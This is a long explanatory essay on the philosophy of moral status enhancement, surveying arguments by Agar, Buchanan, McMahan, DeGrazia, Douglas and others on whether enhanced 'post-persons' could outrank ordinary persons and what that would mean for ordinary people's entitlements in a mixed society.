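# Can a society of ordinary persons become a mixed society with enhanced beings without violating existing moral entitlements?

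## What is a mixed society, and whose entitlements are in question?

Some philosophers think that biotechnology, or machinery connected to the brain, could one day produce beings who matter more morally than people do now. A mixed society is one in which such beings live alongside ordinary people. None exists, and philosophers disagree about whether one could. If one could, it would matter what its ordinary members would still be entitled to, and whether a society of ordinary people could become mixed without wronging anyone.

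Suppose that over two generations, gene editing and brain implants have given one in fifty of a country's citizens powers of reasoning as far above the usual human range as that range is above a chimpanzee's. An enhanced engineer and an unenhanced bus driver both need a liver transplant, and the hospital has one liver. The driver has waited longer, and the surgeons would once have given it to him without much discussion. Now someone on the ethics committee asks whether the engineer has the stronger claim because she herself counts for more than the driver, regardless of her wealth or usefulness, roughly as most people think a child counts for more than a cat. If she does, the committee may be right to let the driver die, and he will have no grounds for complaint against the surgeons.

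### Standing, status and persons

Much of the vocabulary for cases like this comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Nicholas Agar. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) adopts Buchanan's definition of moral standing: a being has it "if it counts morally, in its own right". Moral status is comparative, so two beings can both have standing while one counts for more than the other. In Agar's example of a burning building, it is a moral mistake to save a rock rather than a cat, or a cat rather than a person.

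Status also concerns how a being counts. In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, the philosopher Ron Sandler treats it as the kind of consideration a being is due: compassion if it can suffer, rights if it can run its own life, and perhaps gratitude or loyalty if it has the right history. He adds that status alone does not settle how a being should be treated. Dogs and dolphins are both due compassion, for example, but taking them for walks is a way to show it only to dogs.

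In this literature, a person is a being with the capacities that give a typical adult human her moral status. Philosophers dispute which capacities those are. Followers of Kant point to practical reasoning and the ability to hold others to account and answer for oneself. Followers of Locke point to self-consciousness and an awareness of having interests that last over time. Agar intends his argument to work on either view. Most writers agree that all persons have the same moral status, however well or badly they reason.

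*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, calls this shared level "full moral status" and describes how unsettled it is who has it. Infants and severely cognitively impaired adults lack the sophisticated capacities that most philosophers list as grounds for full moral status, though ordinary moral opinion gives them the same status as everyone else. They would also be among the ordinary members of a mixed society, and an argument that ties status to capacity would call their status into question before the bus driver's.

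An ordinary person (Buchanan and Agar write "mere person") meets the conditions for being a person and for nothing higher. A post-person also meets the conditions for something higher, so post-persons are still persons. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009) prefers the term "supra-persons", which he defines as beings whose psychological capacities would exceed human ones by more than human ones exceed those of the highest animals. He then asks whether they would also have a higher status. From here on, "enhanced being" means a being with capacities far beyond the present human range. Such a being is a post-person only if its extra capacity brings extra status.

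In Agar's sense, a mixed society consists of ordinary persons and post-persons. But a country might contain enhanced beings for decades before anyone could settle their moral status, and people have made terrible mistakes about moral status before. Aristotle held that some human beings were natural slaves because they lacked foresight and the capacity to deliberate. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* recounts that defenders of slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often appealed to racial theories with no evidence behind them. So where status is in dispute, "mixed society" will also cover any society of ordinary persons and enhanced beings, whatever their actual moral status.

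### What enhancement would change

Giving a sheep the mental powers of a human being would raise its moral status, so it would be wrong for farmers to slaughter it, even if it were spiteful. Giving a man more empathy would improve his conduct but not change his moral status, so his claim to a liver transplant would stay the same. Agar calls the first change a moral status enhancement and the second a moral disposition enhancement, and he is concerned only with status enhancement.

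On a Kantian view, persons are entitled to respect because they can make moral judgments, so enhancing that capacity might both improve their conduct and raise their moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* also predicts that beings who reason better about morality will, other things being equal, treat everyone better, including ordinary humans. That is reassuring if the danger is cruelty, but it doesn't help the bus driver. If the engineer really has a right to the liver, a committee that reasons better is more certain to give it to her.

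How post-persons come into being affects who gains. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, distinguishes between creating post-persons from nothing and enhancing existing persons. A citizen who becomes a post-person may gain, since others can no longer sacrifice her so easily, and she keeps her citizenship, house and pension. A newly created post-person has no earlier life against which to measure a gain, and no place yet in the country's institutions.

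Douglas adds the condition that the enhanced citizen must remain the same individual. McMahan's work suggests that this may not be enough. He holds that a being's interest in a future good shrinks with the psychological distance between the being now and the same being when it would enjoy the good, and that a rise from very low capacities to high ones always creates a large distance. He is discussing raising a severely limited human being to the normal level. The step from the normal level to a supra-person would be at least as large, so a person who accepted it might have less of a stake in the result than she supposed. But she could plan for the change and perhaps remember her old life afterwards, which a fetus cannot do, and this should narrow the distance somewhat.

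### Four kinds of entitlement

A moral entitlement is something a being can claim from others as its due, whether or not the law backs the claim. Four kinds are at stake in a mixed society, and they do not all depend on status in the same way.

The most basic entitlement is protection from harm. Others may not kill a person, injure her or use her in dangerous experiments without her consent. Philosophers use the term "inviolability" for a being's protection against sacrifice for the benefit of others. McMahan thinks that few people believe in absolute inviolability, since most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could save a very large number from murder. Persons have a very high degree of inviolability, while animals have little, and this contrast makes Agar fear for ordinary persons once somebody has a higher moral status than they do.

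The liver case and rescue cases both involve the second kind of claim, to aid and scarce resources. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human being or a cognitively superior post-human, and who does not know whether the post-human has the higher status. According to the argument, saving the human might be wrong, but saving the post-human cannot be, because a rescuer may choose either one even if they are equals. So the rescuer ought to save the post-human. If this is sound, ordinary persons would begin to lose out as soon as anyone seriously suspected a difference in status, well before anyone had shown it. The argument has a gap, though. Even if a rescuer may choose either of two equals on one occasion, a hospital that chose the post-human every time would deny ordinary patients an equal chance if the patients were in fact equals.

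Civil and political rights, such as the vote, are also in question. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) raises a possible argument, without endorsing it, that starts from arrangements most people accept. Adults run political institutions that bar children from taking part and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of far more sophisticated coordination might claim the same right to set up institutions too complicated for ordinary persons, who would then be unable to participate effectively in politics. The enhanced beings in this example would not need a higher moral status, only sufficiently greater abilities.

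Agar does not discuss property among the things ordinary persons stand to lose. The omission is a little odd, because property may be the easiest of the four entitlements to devalue without changing the law or injuring anyone. People hold land and savings under rules their society can change, so ownership depends less directly on moral status than the right not to be killed does. But Douglas counts competitive disadvantage among the harms enhancement can do to the unenhanced, and enhanced buyers could outbid everyone else for houses in any city they liked, so an ordinary person might keep all her property and money but be able to buy very little with them.

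### Violation and loss

A man is sitting in the priority seat of a crowded train when a stronger passenger hauls him out and sits down. The man is still entitled to the seat, and the other passenger has violated that entitlement. The next day he is in the same seat when a woman on crutches gets on, and now he has to stand. He has lost his entitlement because she has a better claim, and she does him no wrong by sitting down.

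The man himself did not change when the woman boarded. Agar fears something similar for ordinary persons. They would keep all their capacities but lose some of what they had been able to claim, simply because post-persons, whom he describes as "especially morally needy beings", had arrived. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the man on the train may break his own leg next year, and then somebody will give him a seat, but an ordinary person cannot expect to become a post-person unless enhancement is open to him.

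People can end up worse off without their entitlements being violated or lost. An entitlement can stay in force but be justifiably overridden, as when killing one person is the only way to save a great many. It can also stay in force but secure less for its holder. Sandler argues that creating enhanced humans would not in itself undermine anyone else's moral status, because ordinary humans would keep the capacities and relationships on which their status rests. A reader objected that if most chickens acquired the abilities of chimpanzees, people sharing out scarce food would give the enhanced ones priority, and the remaining chickens would have grounds to worry even though their own status had not changed.

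Sandler accepted the point about treatment but denied that it showed anything wrong. Each person is due a fair share, and a fair share gets smaller when more people have a claim on the same stock. On this reasoning, the bus driver keeps his entitlement to fair consideration even though he doesn't get the liver. Sandler made a large exception, holding that it is wrong to intentionally bring about a situation in which some morally considerable individuals have to be sacrificed for others. Agar's complaint has much the same target, since he objects to the decision to create post-persons, not to anything they do afterwards.

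### Where the question came from

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought the worry to a wide public in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and in a talk about the book that May, tying equal rights to a fact about the species. In 1776, he said, women and African-Americans had no political rights because people did not believe they were fully human, as white men with property were. Rights spread as people were proved wrong. Fukuyama therefore bases equality on the observation that people around the world are not all that different from one another. PopMatters' review of the book illustrates the premise with the example that Michael Jordan could outjump almost anyone, but no human being can jump the length of a basketball court.

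Genetic enhancement might make that observation false. Fukuyama expected elites to use it first and to build their social advantages into their children's genes. Thomas Jefferson had written in an 1826 letter to Roger Weightman that most people were not born "with saddles on their backs", nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama borrowed this image to ask what would happen to political rights once people could breed both kinds of people.

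This raises two fears. The first is that enhanced beings might abuse everyone else, violating their rights on a huge scale. The second is that the principle of equality might lose its basis, leaving ordinary people with no equal rights to violate. Agar cites Fukuyama for the first fear, in the form of enslavement, but sets it aside; his article is about the second. Fukuyama's premise is also open to doubt, because people already differ a good deal in how well they reason, and hardly anyone concludes that the better reasoners have more rights.

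That last observation is central to Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which Powell describes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* as the first systematic treatment of the subject. Buchanan doubted that enhancement could raise anybody above the status of a person. McMahan, writing in the same year, asked what gives human beings with severe cognitive limitations a higher status than animals of similar ability, and he used supra-persons to challenge the usual answers. He had read Buchanan's paper before it appeared and suspected that it was right about mere increases in existing capacities. He thought that wholly new capacities might raise someone above the status of a person, but conceded that his speculations "prove nothing".

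Agar's article appeared online in August 2012 and in print in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2013, with a set of commentaries. He argued that even an "orderly transition", without significant violations of ordinary persons' entitlements, would leave them worse off. Douglas replied that benefits might compensate for the losses or outweigh them. Ingmar Persson, in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), granted that higher status is possible but disputed Agar's view of how bad the consequences would be. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, expressed "genuine wonder" that scientists, futurists and now philosophers were willing to contemplate their own obsolescence.

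Agar denied the charge of bias in his reply, which *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* summarises. He appealed to a Rawlsian conception of justice, which puts the interests of the worst off first, and he expected ordinary persons to be the worst off in a mixed society. He restated the whole argument over two chapters of *Truly Human Enhancement* (Agar 2013, usually dated 2014), with a separate section on what complaint ordinary persons could make about the harms they suffer.

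## Could an enhanced being have a higher moral status than a person?

Agar's fear for ordinary persons depends on post-persons being possible, which Buchanan doubted. If his doubts are sound, gene editing could make the engineer far cleverer than the bus driver but could not give her a stronger claim to the liver by raising her moral status.

### Buchanan's case

Buchanan starts from the common view that all persons have the same moral status, which he calls the moral equality assumption. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains that Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, unlike wealth, which increases with every extra dollar. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares it to a driving licence, which allows someone who barely passed the test to drive on the same roads as a racing champion.

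Buchanan holds that a being crosses the threshold by being capable of practical reasoning, or of answering to others for what it does. Since existing differences in these abilities don't affect anyone's moral status, he expects that increasing the abilities further would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

This is a respect-based view of moral status, in the tradition of Kant. The alternative is an interest-based view, on which a being's claims grow with its interests, without sharp divisions. Neiders reports that Buchanan prefers the respect-based view partly because it fits the common belief that animals have a lower status than persons. Buchanan also thinks it can explain why persons are equal, because a being either can answer for itself or can't, and everyone who can is due the same respect.

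Buchanan also objects that nobody has described a threshold for a higher moral status. We can imagine someone who reads a twenty-volume dictionary in minutes, but it is hard to see why she would matter more. He asks how anyone can "explore the moral implications of what we cannot imagine". He also warns against confusing a failure of imagination with incoherence, so he hasn't tried to prove that post-persons are impossible. But he thinks that people who believe in them should explain what would make someone a post-person.

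It is also hard to see what extra protection a post-person could have if persons are already inviolable, so that nobody may sacrifice them. McMahan, who doesn't regard persons as absolutely inviolable, replies that a supra-person's protection could hold in emergencies where a person's would not. Neiders calls this invalid because a rule with an emergency exception can apply equally to everybody. That's true, but McMahan only needs to show that stronger protection is possible, and it is, since a stronger rule could have a narrower exception.

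### Strong and weak thresholds

Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible. He distinguished a strong threshold, above which no improvement in the relevant capacities affects moral status, from a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements do not affect it but larger ones could. Agar uses this distinction to allow for the possibility of post-persons.

Agar's example is a Spanish school that uses a test to sort students into classes. The intermediate class includes students who barely placed above the introductory class and others who narrowly missed the advanced one, and all get the same lessons. A student can improve quite a lot without changing classes, but if she improves enough she will move up.

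Agar suggests treating all differences within the human range, from the minimum for personhood upwards, as moderate. All existing persons would then have equal status, as Buchanan says, but a being far above that range might still have a higher status. This seriously weakens the appeal to existing equality. Similarly, a scientist who had only heated water from 10 to 90 degrees would have seen it stay liquid, but she would be wrong to conclude that it is liquid at every temperature.

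Neiders suspects that Agar has simply replaced Buchanan's threshold with one that suits him better. He argues that whether a threshold is weak depends on the capacity it is based on. Suppose a being is a person because it can have desires about its own desires, as a smoker does when he wishes he didn't want cigarettes. Getting better at this doesn't seem to turn the smoker into a different kind of being. The Spanish school can open an advanced class because there is more Spanish to teach, but for there to be a higher moral status, greater ability would have to give others a new reason to treat someone who has it differently, and the school example doesn't supply one.

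Some philosophers think strong thresholds are the suspicious ones. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports Stan Husi's argument that such thresholds are lopsided, because a being can lose its status by losing a little of the relevant capacity, yet no gain in that capacity would raise its status. Husi finds this too implausible to take seriously. But plenty of ordinary thresholds are lopsided too. A weak swimmer who loses a little strength may drown, while an Olympic champion who gets faster stays afloat just as she did before.

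Douglas has a different worry, which Neiders quotes: it would be "a surprising good fortune for humanity" if the threshold for the highest status lay just below the ability of a typical adult. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, similarly finds a single threshold with all of humanity above it "too congenial to be true". People have a motive to believe that they have the highest status, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully. But the coincidence is smaller than it looks, because if the threshold is the ability to give and answer reasons, any being able to argue about thresholds will be above it. We would still need to explain why there should be no higher thresholds.

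Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects to thresholds of either kind. He argues that any line between equals and unequals drawn by mental capacity is arbitrary, because it attaches a major difference in status to an insignificant difference in fact. This objection counts against both Buchanan and Agar, since each needs at least one important line. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends thresholds by proposing that crossing one changes status moderately instead of radically. This moderate view would allow for post-persons, but suggests that they might outrank ordinary persons by less than Agar fears. Agar expects a large gap because he compares it to the gap between introductory and intermediate Spanish classes, which teach very different things.

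### More of the same, or something new

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than humans do. It might have much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure, rational thought, or flourishing through friendship and creative work. It might also have a capacity that humans lack altogether. The third way involves beings who can split and merge, and is relevant mainly to digital minds.

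It is hard to argue that a being has a higher status because it has more of the capacities ordinary persons already have, since people are egalitarian about all these capacities. People don't generally think that someone who feels intense joy and misery every day deserves more consideration than a placid neighbour. Schwitzgebel sees two ways around this problem. The being might have so much more of the capacity that the difference becomes one of kind, which is the idea behind weak thresholds. Or it might have the same formal status but deserve more weight in practice because it has more at stake.

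McMahan looks to new capacities instead. He points out that most people agree humans rank above animals because of something animals lack. Self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons developed gradually from animal capacities but are now different in kind. Enhancing several human capacities at once might also produce something new, and McMahan offers two candidates.

One is free will in the libertarian sense, meaning that a person's choices are up to her and not fixed by earlier causes. Many people have said that free will sets humans apart from animals, but many philosophers now doubt that humans have it in this sense. Suppose that the idea is coherent, that it matters as much as people have thought, and that humans lack it but supra-persons would have it. Then supra-persons would have what people wrongly believed gave humans their high status. The argument is clever, but it has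 a consequence McMahan doesn't want. If free will was the reason for ranking humans above animals, and humans lack it, they need another reason for ranking themselves above chimpanzees.

The other candidate is an improvement on empathy. A supra-person might experience someone else's mental states while thinking about them from her own point of view. Many philosophers hold that moral agency requires empathy and that high moral status requires moral agency, so a better basis for moral agency might bring a higher status. But a nurse who could feel exactly where a patient hurt would be a better nurse, and it is not obvious that anyone would owe her more than they owed her colleagues. Neiders notes that Agar himself criticizes McMahan for relying too heavily on a link between behaving better and having a higher status.

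Schwitzgebel calls the new capacity Z and leaves it undescribed, since humans may be no more able to understand it than a sea turtle is to understand cryptocurrency. Turtles may deserve some consideration because they can feel pain, and humans more because they can also follow ethical norms, so a being that also has Z might deserve still more. Someone who thinks moral standing depends on only one thing can reject this argument, but those who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans already have them all.

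McMahan also challenges people who would deny that moral status depends on mental capacity. If human beings with the most severe cognitive limitations have the same status as other people, and other people have the same status as supra-persons, then supra-persons have the same status as the most severely limited human beings, even though the gap in capacity between them is more than twice the gap between ordinary people and the highest animals. This is acceptable if capacity is irrelevant, but then something else must explain why people may do things to animals that they may not do to each other. McMahan doubts that species membership explains it, because many people think it is easier to justify killing a human fetus than a human adult. Supra-persons might also belong to a new species, and he finds it odd that anyone should need a biologist to tell them whether it was wrong to sacrifice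 one.

### DeGrazia's second threshold

The philosopher David DeGrazia argues by comparison with animals that a respect-based view of moral status with one threshold should accept a second. According to Wilson's (2012) summary in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, DeGrazia claims that post-persons would have as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals.

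DeGrazia imagines a population in 2145 whose members typically learn ten or twelve languages. They judge moral questions as reliably under stress as at leisure, and they suffer from weakness of will so rarely that they regard it as a psychological disorder. To these post-persons, ordinary persons look like haphazard moral agents. An ordinary person might protest that she can answer for what she does, but so, to some extent, can a dog that has learned to come when called or a small child who knows not to hit other children. If a dog's slight accountability doesn't make it the equal of a person, post-persons could say that a person's moderate accountability doesn't make her equal to them.

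Wilson objects that DeGrazia's argument presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false. That would be a flaw if the argument were meant to prove that post-persons have a higher moral status than persons, but DeGrazia can still fairly ask why the line falls below ordinary persons and nowhere else.

Buchanan replies that even the cleverest dog is not accountable for reasons at all, so people and dogs don't differ merely in degree. Once a being can respond to reasons, others have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, need a special justification for coercing it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan can't see how having more of the same ability could change anything as important. On his view, the people of 2145 would be more admirable than ordinary persons but would not have a higher status. He adds that DeGrazia must either give up thresholds and accept a different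 status for every degree of accountability, which hardly anyone would want to apply to human beings, or keep thresholds and say where the higher one is.

In his reply to his critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia grants that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs. Children are harder for Buchanan because they become accountable gradually, though he can call them borderline cases. It also seems unfair to demand an exact location for the higher threshold when nobody has given one for the lower. But Buchanan's point about importance is difficult to answer. The ability to reason explains why it is wrong to manage a person the way one trains a dog. DeGrazia needs to identify an equally large change in how others should treat a being who reasons superbly, and explain why superb reasoning would require it. He can't simply say that it would be harder to justify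 sacrificing such a being, because that is the claim in dispute.

### Agar's induction

Agar accepts that nobody can describe a higher threshold, and tries to explain why. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic, can work through the key steps with pencil and paper. He thinks practical reasoning is similar, so anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could reason that way herself, however clumsily, and would therefore be a post-person. On this account, ordinary persons would be unable to describe post-personhood even if it were possible, so their failure to describe it is weak evidence that it is impossible.

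Agar recognises that this isn't evidence in favour either, so he adds an inductive argument. A person could in principle know English perfectly, because its speakers know only a finite number of words and rules. Mathematics has no such limit, and Agar thinks practical reasoning is like mathematics. Within the range of minds encountered so far, many philosophers recognise three statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient animals such as sheep and toads, and the status of persons. Since minds could extend far beyond the human range, Agar thinks there are probably more statuses. He thinks much more intelligent beings would probably recognise a higher one, and that ordinary persons ought to defer to their judgment.

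Agar calls this argument moderately strong. He says it is stronger than the case for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe because it starts from three observed statuses rather than one inhabited planet.

There may be fewer than three moral statuses. Agar argues that a rock has a moral status of zero rather than none, because a person can choose between saving a rock and saving a child but cannot choose between a child and the concept of roundness. But a rock does not count morally in its own right, and it is strange to treat not counting as the lowest moral status. Excluding the rock leaves two statuses, with a single step between them.

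Keeping the rock doesn't help Agar as much as he needs. Neiders points out that animals outrank rocks because they are sentient, and that persons outrank animals because they have a different kind of ability, such as accountability. Neither step came from having more of what the lower group already had. If the pattern continues, beings with some completely new ability would have a higher status, but the pattern gives no reason to expect the same of beings who are simply better at practical reasoning. That is the opposite of what Agar's argument about unlimited improvement would suggest, and much closer to McMahan's proposal.

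Neiders also doubts that practical reasoning can improve forever. A doctor choosing a drug for a well-understood illness may reach the best decision available, which extra intelligence could not improve. Agar could reply that harder decisions leave more room for improvement. But even endless room for improvement would not show that status changes somewhere along the way, and a series of past changes does not establish that another will follow. Someone who had seen ice, water and steam could guess correctly that more heat would produce a fourth state, because a hot enough gas becomes a plasma. But a child who has learned to crawl, walk and then run will still be running however fast she gets.

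The comparison with life on other planets makes the argument look stronger than it is, for a similar reason. There are billions of planets, all governed by the same physical laws, so each suitable one is another chance for life to arise, as it already has once. But nobody knows whether there are further points above the human range at which moral status could change. Agar's induction gives a weak reason to keep an open mind about new capacities, and almost no reason to think that greater intelligence alone would make anyone a post-person.

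### Stronger claims without a higher status

DeGrazia himself tentatively prefers to drop levels of status altogether. Every sentient being would have the same status, and differences in treatment would depend on interests. On this view, if four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the people may throw the dog overboard because it loses less by dying, even though it has the same status as they do.

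Douglas pointed out that ordinary persons could still lose out to enhanced beings even if this is true. One being can have a better claim than another because its interests matter more, which is a difference of status. It can also have a better claim because it has more interests, or stronger ones, even if the same interest would matter equally in anyone. Suppose the liver would give the bus driver another twenty years and the engineer another two hundred. If the hospital counts every year equally, whoever lives it, the engineer gets the liver.

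Sandler's distinction between status and treatment supports a similar conclusion. His National Humanities Center essay describes mice engineered for better memory and learning, and for lifespans up to 65% longer. Such a mouse may need a more interesting cage, and it has more to lose by dying early. But its status would rise only if it were owed a new kind of consideration, such as respect for its own decisions.

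### Could enhancement lower a being's status?

Gray accepts that enhanced beings might have greater abilities and richer inner lives, but argues that their moral status would be lower than that of ordinary persons. Gray proposes that status should depend on vulnerability, so the more easily a being can suffer harm, the more protection it deserves. Doctors already use implanted electrodes to treat depression and other disorders, and researchers can use light to control particular neurons in mice. Gray imagines later versions of these techniques that let people block pain or calm their fear at will, which would make them less vulnerable.

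To support this, Gray describes a patient who needs an organ and two nearby hospitals with willing donors, one that uses anaesthetics and one that does not believe in them. Surgeons should obviously take the organ from the donor who won't feel the operation. Gray argues that, for the same reason, they should take an organ from an enhanced being who could switch off pain rather than from an ordinary person. Similarly, enhanced passengers on the *Titanic* should be last into the lifeboats, because they could drown without terror or pain.

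But the hospital case only shows that it is better to cause less pain. A patient under anaesthetic does not lose moral status. As with the liver, the difference lies in how much each being has to lose, and pain is only part of that. An enhanced passenger who drowns calmly may still lose two centuries of life. Gray answers that enhanced beings would already have experienced more in the same number of years, but that depends on how old they are and how they have spent their time.

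Gray also mentions Jo Cameron, who at 71 felt little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. Surely she does not count for less than her neighbours, though she might seem to if vulnerability settled status. Gray would say that status changes only when vulnerability changes in many ways at once, so ordinary people all stay on the same level. That makes vulnerability a weak threshold, and like Agar's, it raises the question of why a large enough difference should change a being's status rather than just how much a particular injury matters. Animals are also a problem, because many are more vulnerable than people. Gray suspects that their inner lives are less rich and their losses less deep, but is willing to raise their status if that is wrong.

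### A change in status or a change in power

If Buchanan is right, any number of enhanced beings could join a society without changing anyone's moral status. A hospital that passed over a bus driver because an engineer was cleverer would wrong the driver, and so would a government that took away his protection against dangerous experiments for the same reason. Enhanced beings might be powerful enough to get away with both, but that power would not give them a higher moral status.

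If a large enough improvement or a new capacity creates post-persons, some of the driver's claims may lapse when they arrive. He could then lose the liver to a post-person without anyone violating his entitlements, even if both stood to gain the same number of years. Agar's orderly transition depends on this possibility. The arguments for it are stronger if post-persons have a new capacity than if they merely reason well, but nobody has yet described a capacity that would clearly raise status.

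On an interest-based view, the driver's status stays the same, but he may still lose the liver. He might not care much whether he loses it because the engineer has a higher status or because she has more to lose. The difference would matter if he needed the liver to survive the year and she wanted it to extend her life from two hundred years to two hundred and one. If they had equal status, his claim would be at least as strong as hers, but a higher status could let her smaller need outweigh his larger one.

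In Gray's view, ordinary persons would have stronger claims than enhanced beings and would probably outnumber them at the start of a transition. Gray therefore worries more about how ordinary persons would treat enhanced beings than about the reverse.

Power could shift whichever of these views is correct. Douglas gives the example of institutions too complicated for ordinary persons to take part in, which would require only a large difference in ability. A country could therefore face arguments about who should vote and govern long before anyone had shown that any of its citizens was a post-person.

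## What does an orderly transition assume?

In the second half of his article, Agar sets this uncertainty aside. He supposes that everyone recognises and respects degrees of moral status, and that nobody imposes a burden on ordinary persons without a moral justification. Under these assumptions, a society of ordinary persons becomes a mixed society "without significant violations of the moral entitlements of mere persons", which is what he means by an orderly transition.

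An orderly transition protects less than the phrase suggests, because it protects only the entitlements that ordinary persons still hold. If the bus driver's claim to the liver has lapsed, he could die without it in an orderly transition. The word "significant" also allows some real wrongs. No change on this scale could happen without a few, but Agar doesn't say how many would be too many. Several hundred unlawful evictions might seem insignificant in a country of fifty million, though not to the people evicted.

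Read literally, the phrase would cover a country that locked up its first post-persons, since this need not violate any ordinary person's entitlements. Agar rules this out with a separate assumption that people respect each degree of status. He needs that assumption because ordinary persons would probably hold most of the power when the first post-persons arrived.

Agar assumes that post-persons never abuse their power, yet he still expects ordinary persons to do badly. His main reason is that post-persons could rightly sacrifice them to secure great benefits, in what he calls supreme opportunities. A supporter of enhancement could answer Fukuyama's fear of enslavement by promising strict laws or kinder post-persons, but if Agar is right, good behaviour by post-persons would not make a mixed society safe for ordinary persons.

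Some other kinds of transition could be better for ordinary persons than an orderly one. Agar's post-persons treat ordinary persons "exactly as they deserve", which excludes generosity as well as abuse. Similarly, a landlord who follows the lease exactly never raises the rent early but never overlooks a late payment. Ordinary persons would be better off if post-persons declined some of what they were due.

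### Fair decisions and earlier mistakes

Agar takes his model from climate change. Some commentators expect people to fight over food and shelter as usable land disappears, but he replies that they might not. Officials could share out what was left according to every relevant moral criterion, and some people would still starve. Their complaint would be against whoever made the earlier choices that led to the shortage, not against the officials.

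Agar says that ordinary persons may not complain when post-persons sacrifice them, because the difference in status makes the sacrifice legitimate. But they may complain about the decision to create post-persons, which nobody was obliged to make. In a mixed society, post-persons would be like airline gate staff who draw lots fairly to decide which passenger to leave behind on an overbooked flight. The passenger should be angry at whoever sold 200 tickets for 180 seats, not at the gate staff.

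Agar also borrows an attitude to risk from the climate debate. He isn't certain that post-persons are possible, or that their arrival would go badly. But he thinks a bad outcome would be serious enough that even a moderate probability of it justifies prevention, just as people can have good reason to cut emissions before they are sure of the damage. He accepts that some people would benefit, as workers and investors do from industries that produce greenhouse gases.

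The comparison with climate change shows how everyone could act rightly at the end of a process that somebody was wrong to begin, but the two cases differ in other ways. Climate change leaves less to share, whereas post-persons might produce more of almost everything, and ordinary persons would lose out because their claims on it had weakened. It would also be harder to separate the culprits from the victims, because ordinary persons would have chosen to create the first post-persons, and some of those who chose might later be sacrificed. A driver who campaigned for the enhancement programme has less to complain about than one who voted against it or was born afterwards.

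### Five premises

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar gave his assumptions a section of their own, ahead of his case that a change in status would harm ordinary persons. The idea of an orderly transition contains at least five of them, and a society could meet some without meeting the rest:

1. Some enhanced beings really do have a higher moral status than ordinary persons.
2. Somebody can tell which beings these are.
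3. Ordinary persons and post-persons both accept the answer.
4. Post-persons do to ordinary persons only what morality permits.
5. Any shift of power to post-persons happens without disorder.

Buchanan suspects that no enhanced being has a higher status. If he is right, the driver's entitlements never lapse. A transition could then avoid violations only if enhanced beings claimed nothing on the basis of a higher status, in which case the losses that worry Agar would not occur.

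If post-persons exist but nobody can identify them, conscientious people will make mistakes in both directions. One country might take claims away from ordinary persons for the sake of beings who are merely clever, while another might refuse post-persons what it owes them. Neither country could discover its mistake just by checking that everyone was sincere.

Either ordinary persons or post-persons might not accept that post-persons have a higher moral status. If ordinary persons do not accept it, they will see every justified killing as murder. If post-persons do not accept it, perhaps because their parents raised them to think that all persons are equal, they would forgo things they were entitled to, and ordinary persons would keep their current position.

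If post-persons acted immorally, people would again have reason to fear enslavement, and they could object to creating post-persons without a theory of moral status. Disorder is a separate concern because ordinary persons could cause it even if every post-person acted morally.

### Deferring to cleverer judges

Agar's theory makes it hard for ordinary persons to recognise a higher status, because under that theory they cannot understand what the status is based on. He imagines a being just below a threshold who notices how often creatures of another kind make its own kind suffer, but doesn't understand why. The higher beings might be correctly redirecting suffering to those who count for less, or they might be bullies, and the lower being would find it hard to tell which.

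Agar's solution is for ordinary persons to defer on moral status to cognitively enhanced beings, who understand it better, provided those beings are sincere. He already defers in this way about mathematics: he finds it absurd that 0.999…, with the nines going on for ever, should equal exactly 1, but he believes it because people much better at mathematics tell him so. He draws support from the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those that people would agree to if they were ideally rational and well informed. Enhanced beings would also fall short of this ideal, but they would come closer, because they would know every morally relevant fact that ordinary persons know and further facts about status.

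The mathematical example is a poor match, though. A teacher can explain to a doubtful twelve-year-old why 0.999… equals 1: a third is 0.333…, three times that is 0.999…, and three thirds make 1. On Agar's account, no post-person could explain a higher moral status to an ordinary person in the same way. Ordinary people also believe theorems whose proofs they could not follow, but they have evidence that mathematicians are reliable, because the results outsiders can check keep coming out right and rival mathematicians look for one another's mistakes. It is difficult to think of a comparable test for judges of moral status.

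David Wasserman, another commentator on the article, doubts that ordinary persons would have good reason to defer. Agar expects expert reasoning to settle moral truths eventually, as it settles mathematical ones. Wasserman regards this as extreme even for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover. He points out that Smith relies on something much more modest, the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women.

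That history raises another problem for Agar. On each of those questions, people moved towards agreement by giving up belief in differences of rank. Enhanced beings who continued in that direction might conclude that there are fewer moral statuses than people think. Slaves, workers and women also made many of the arguments, which is a reason to doubt that those with the highest status see questions of status most clearly.

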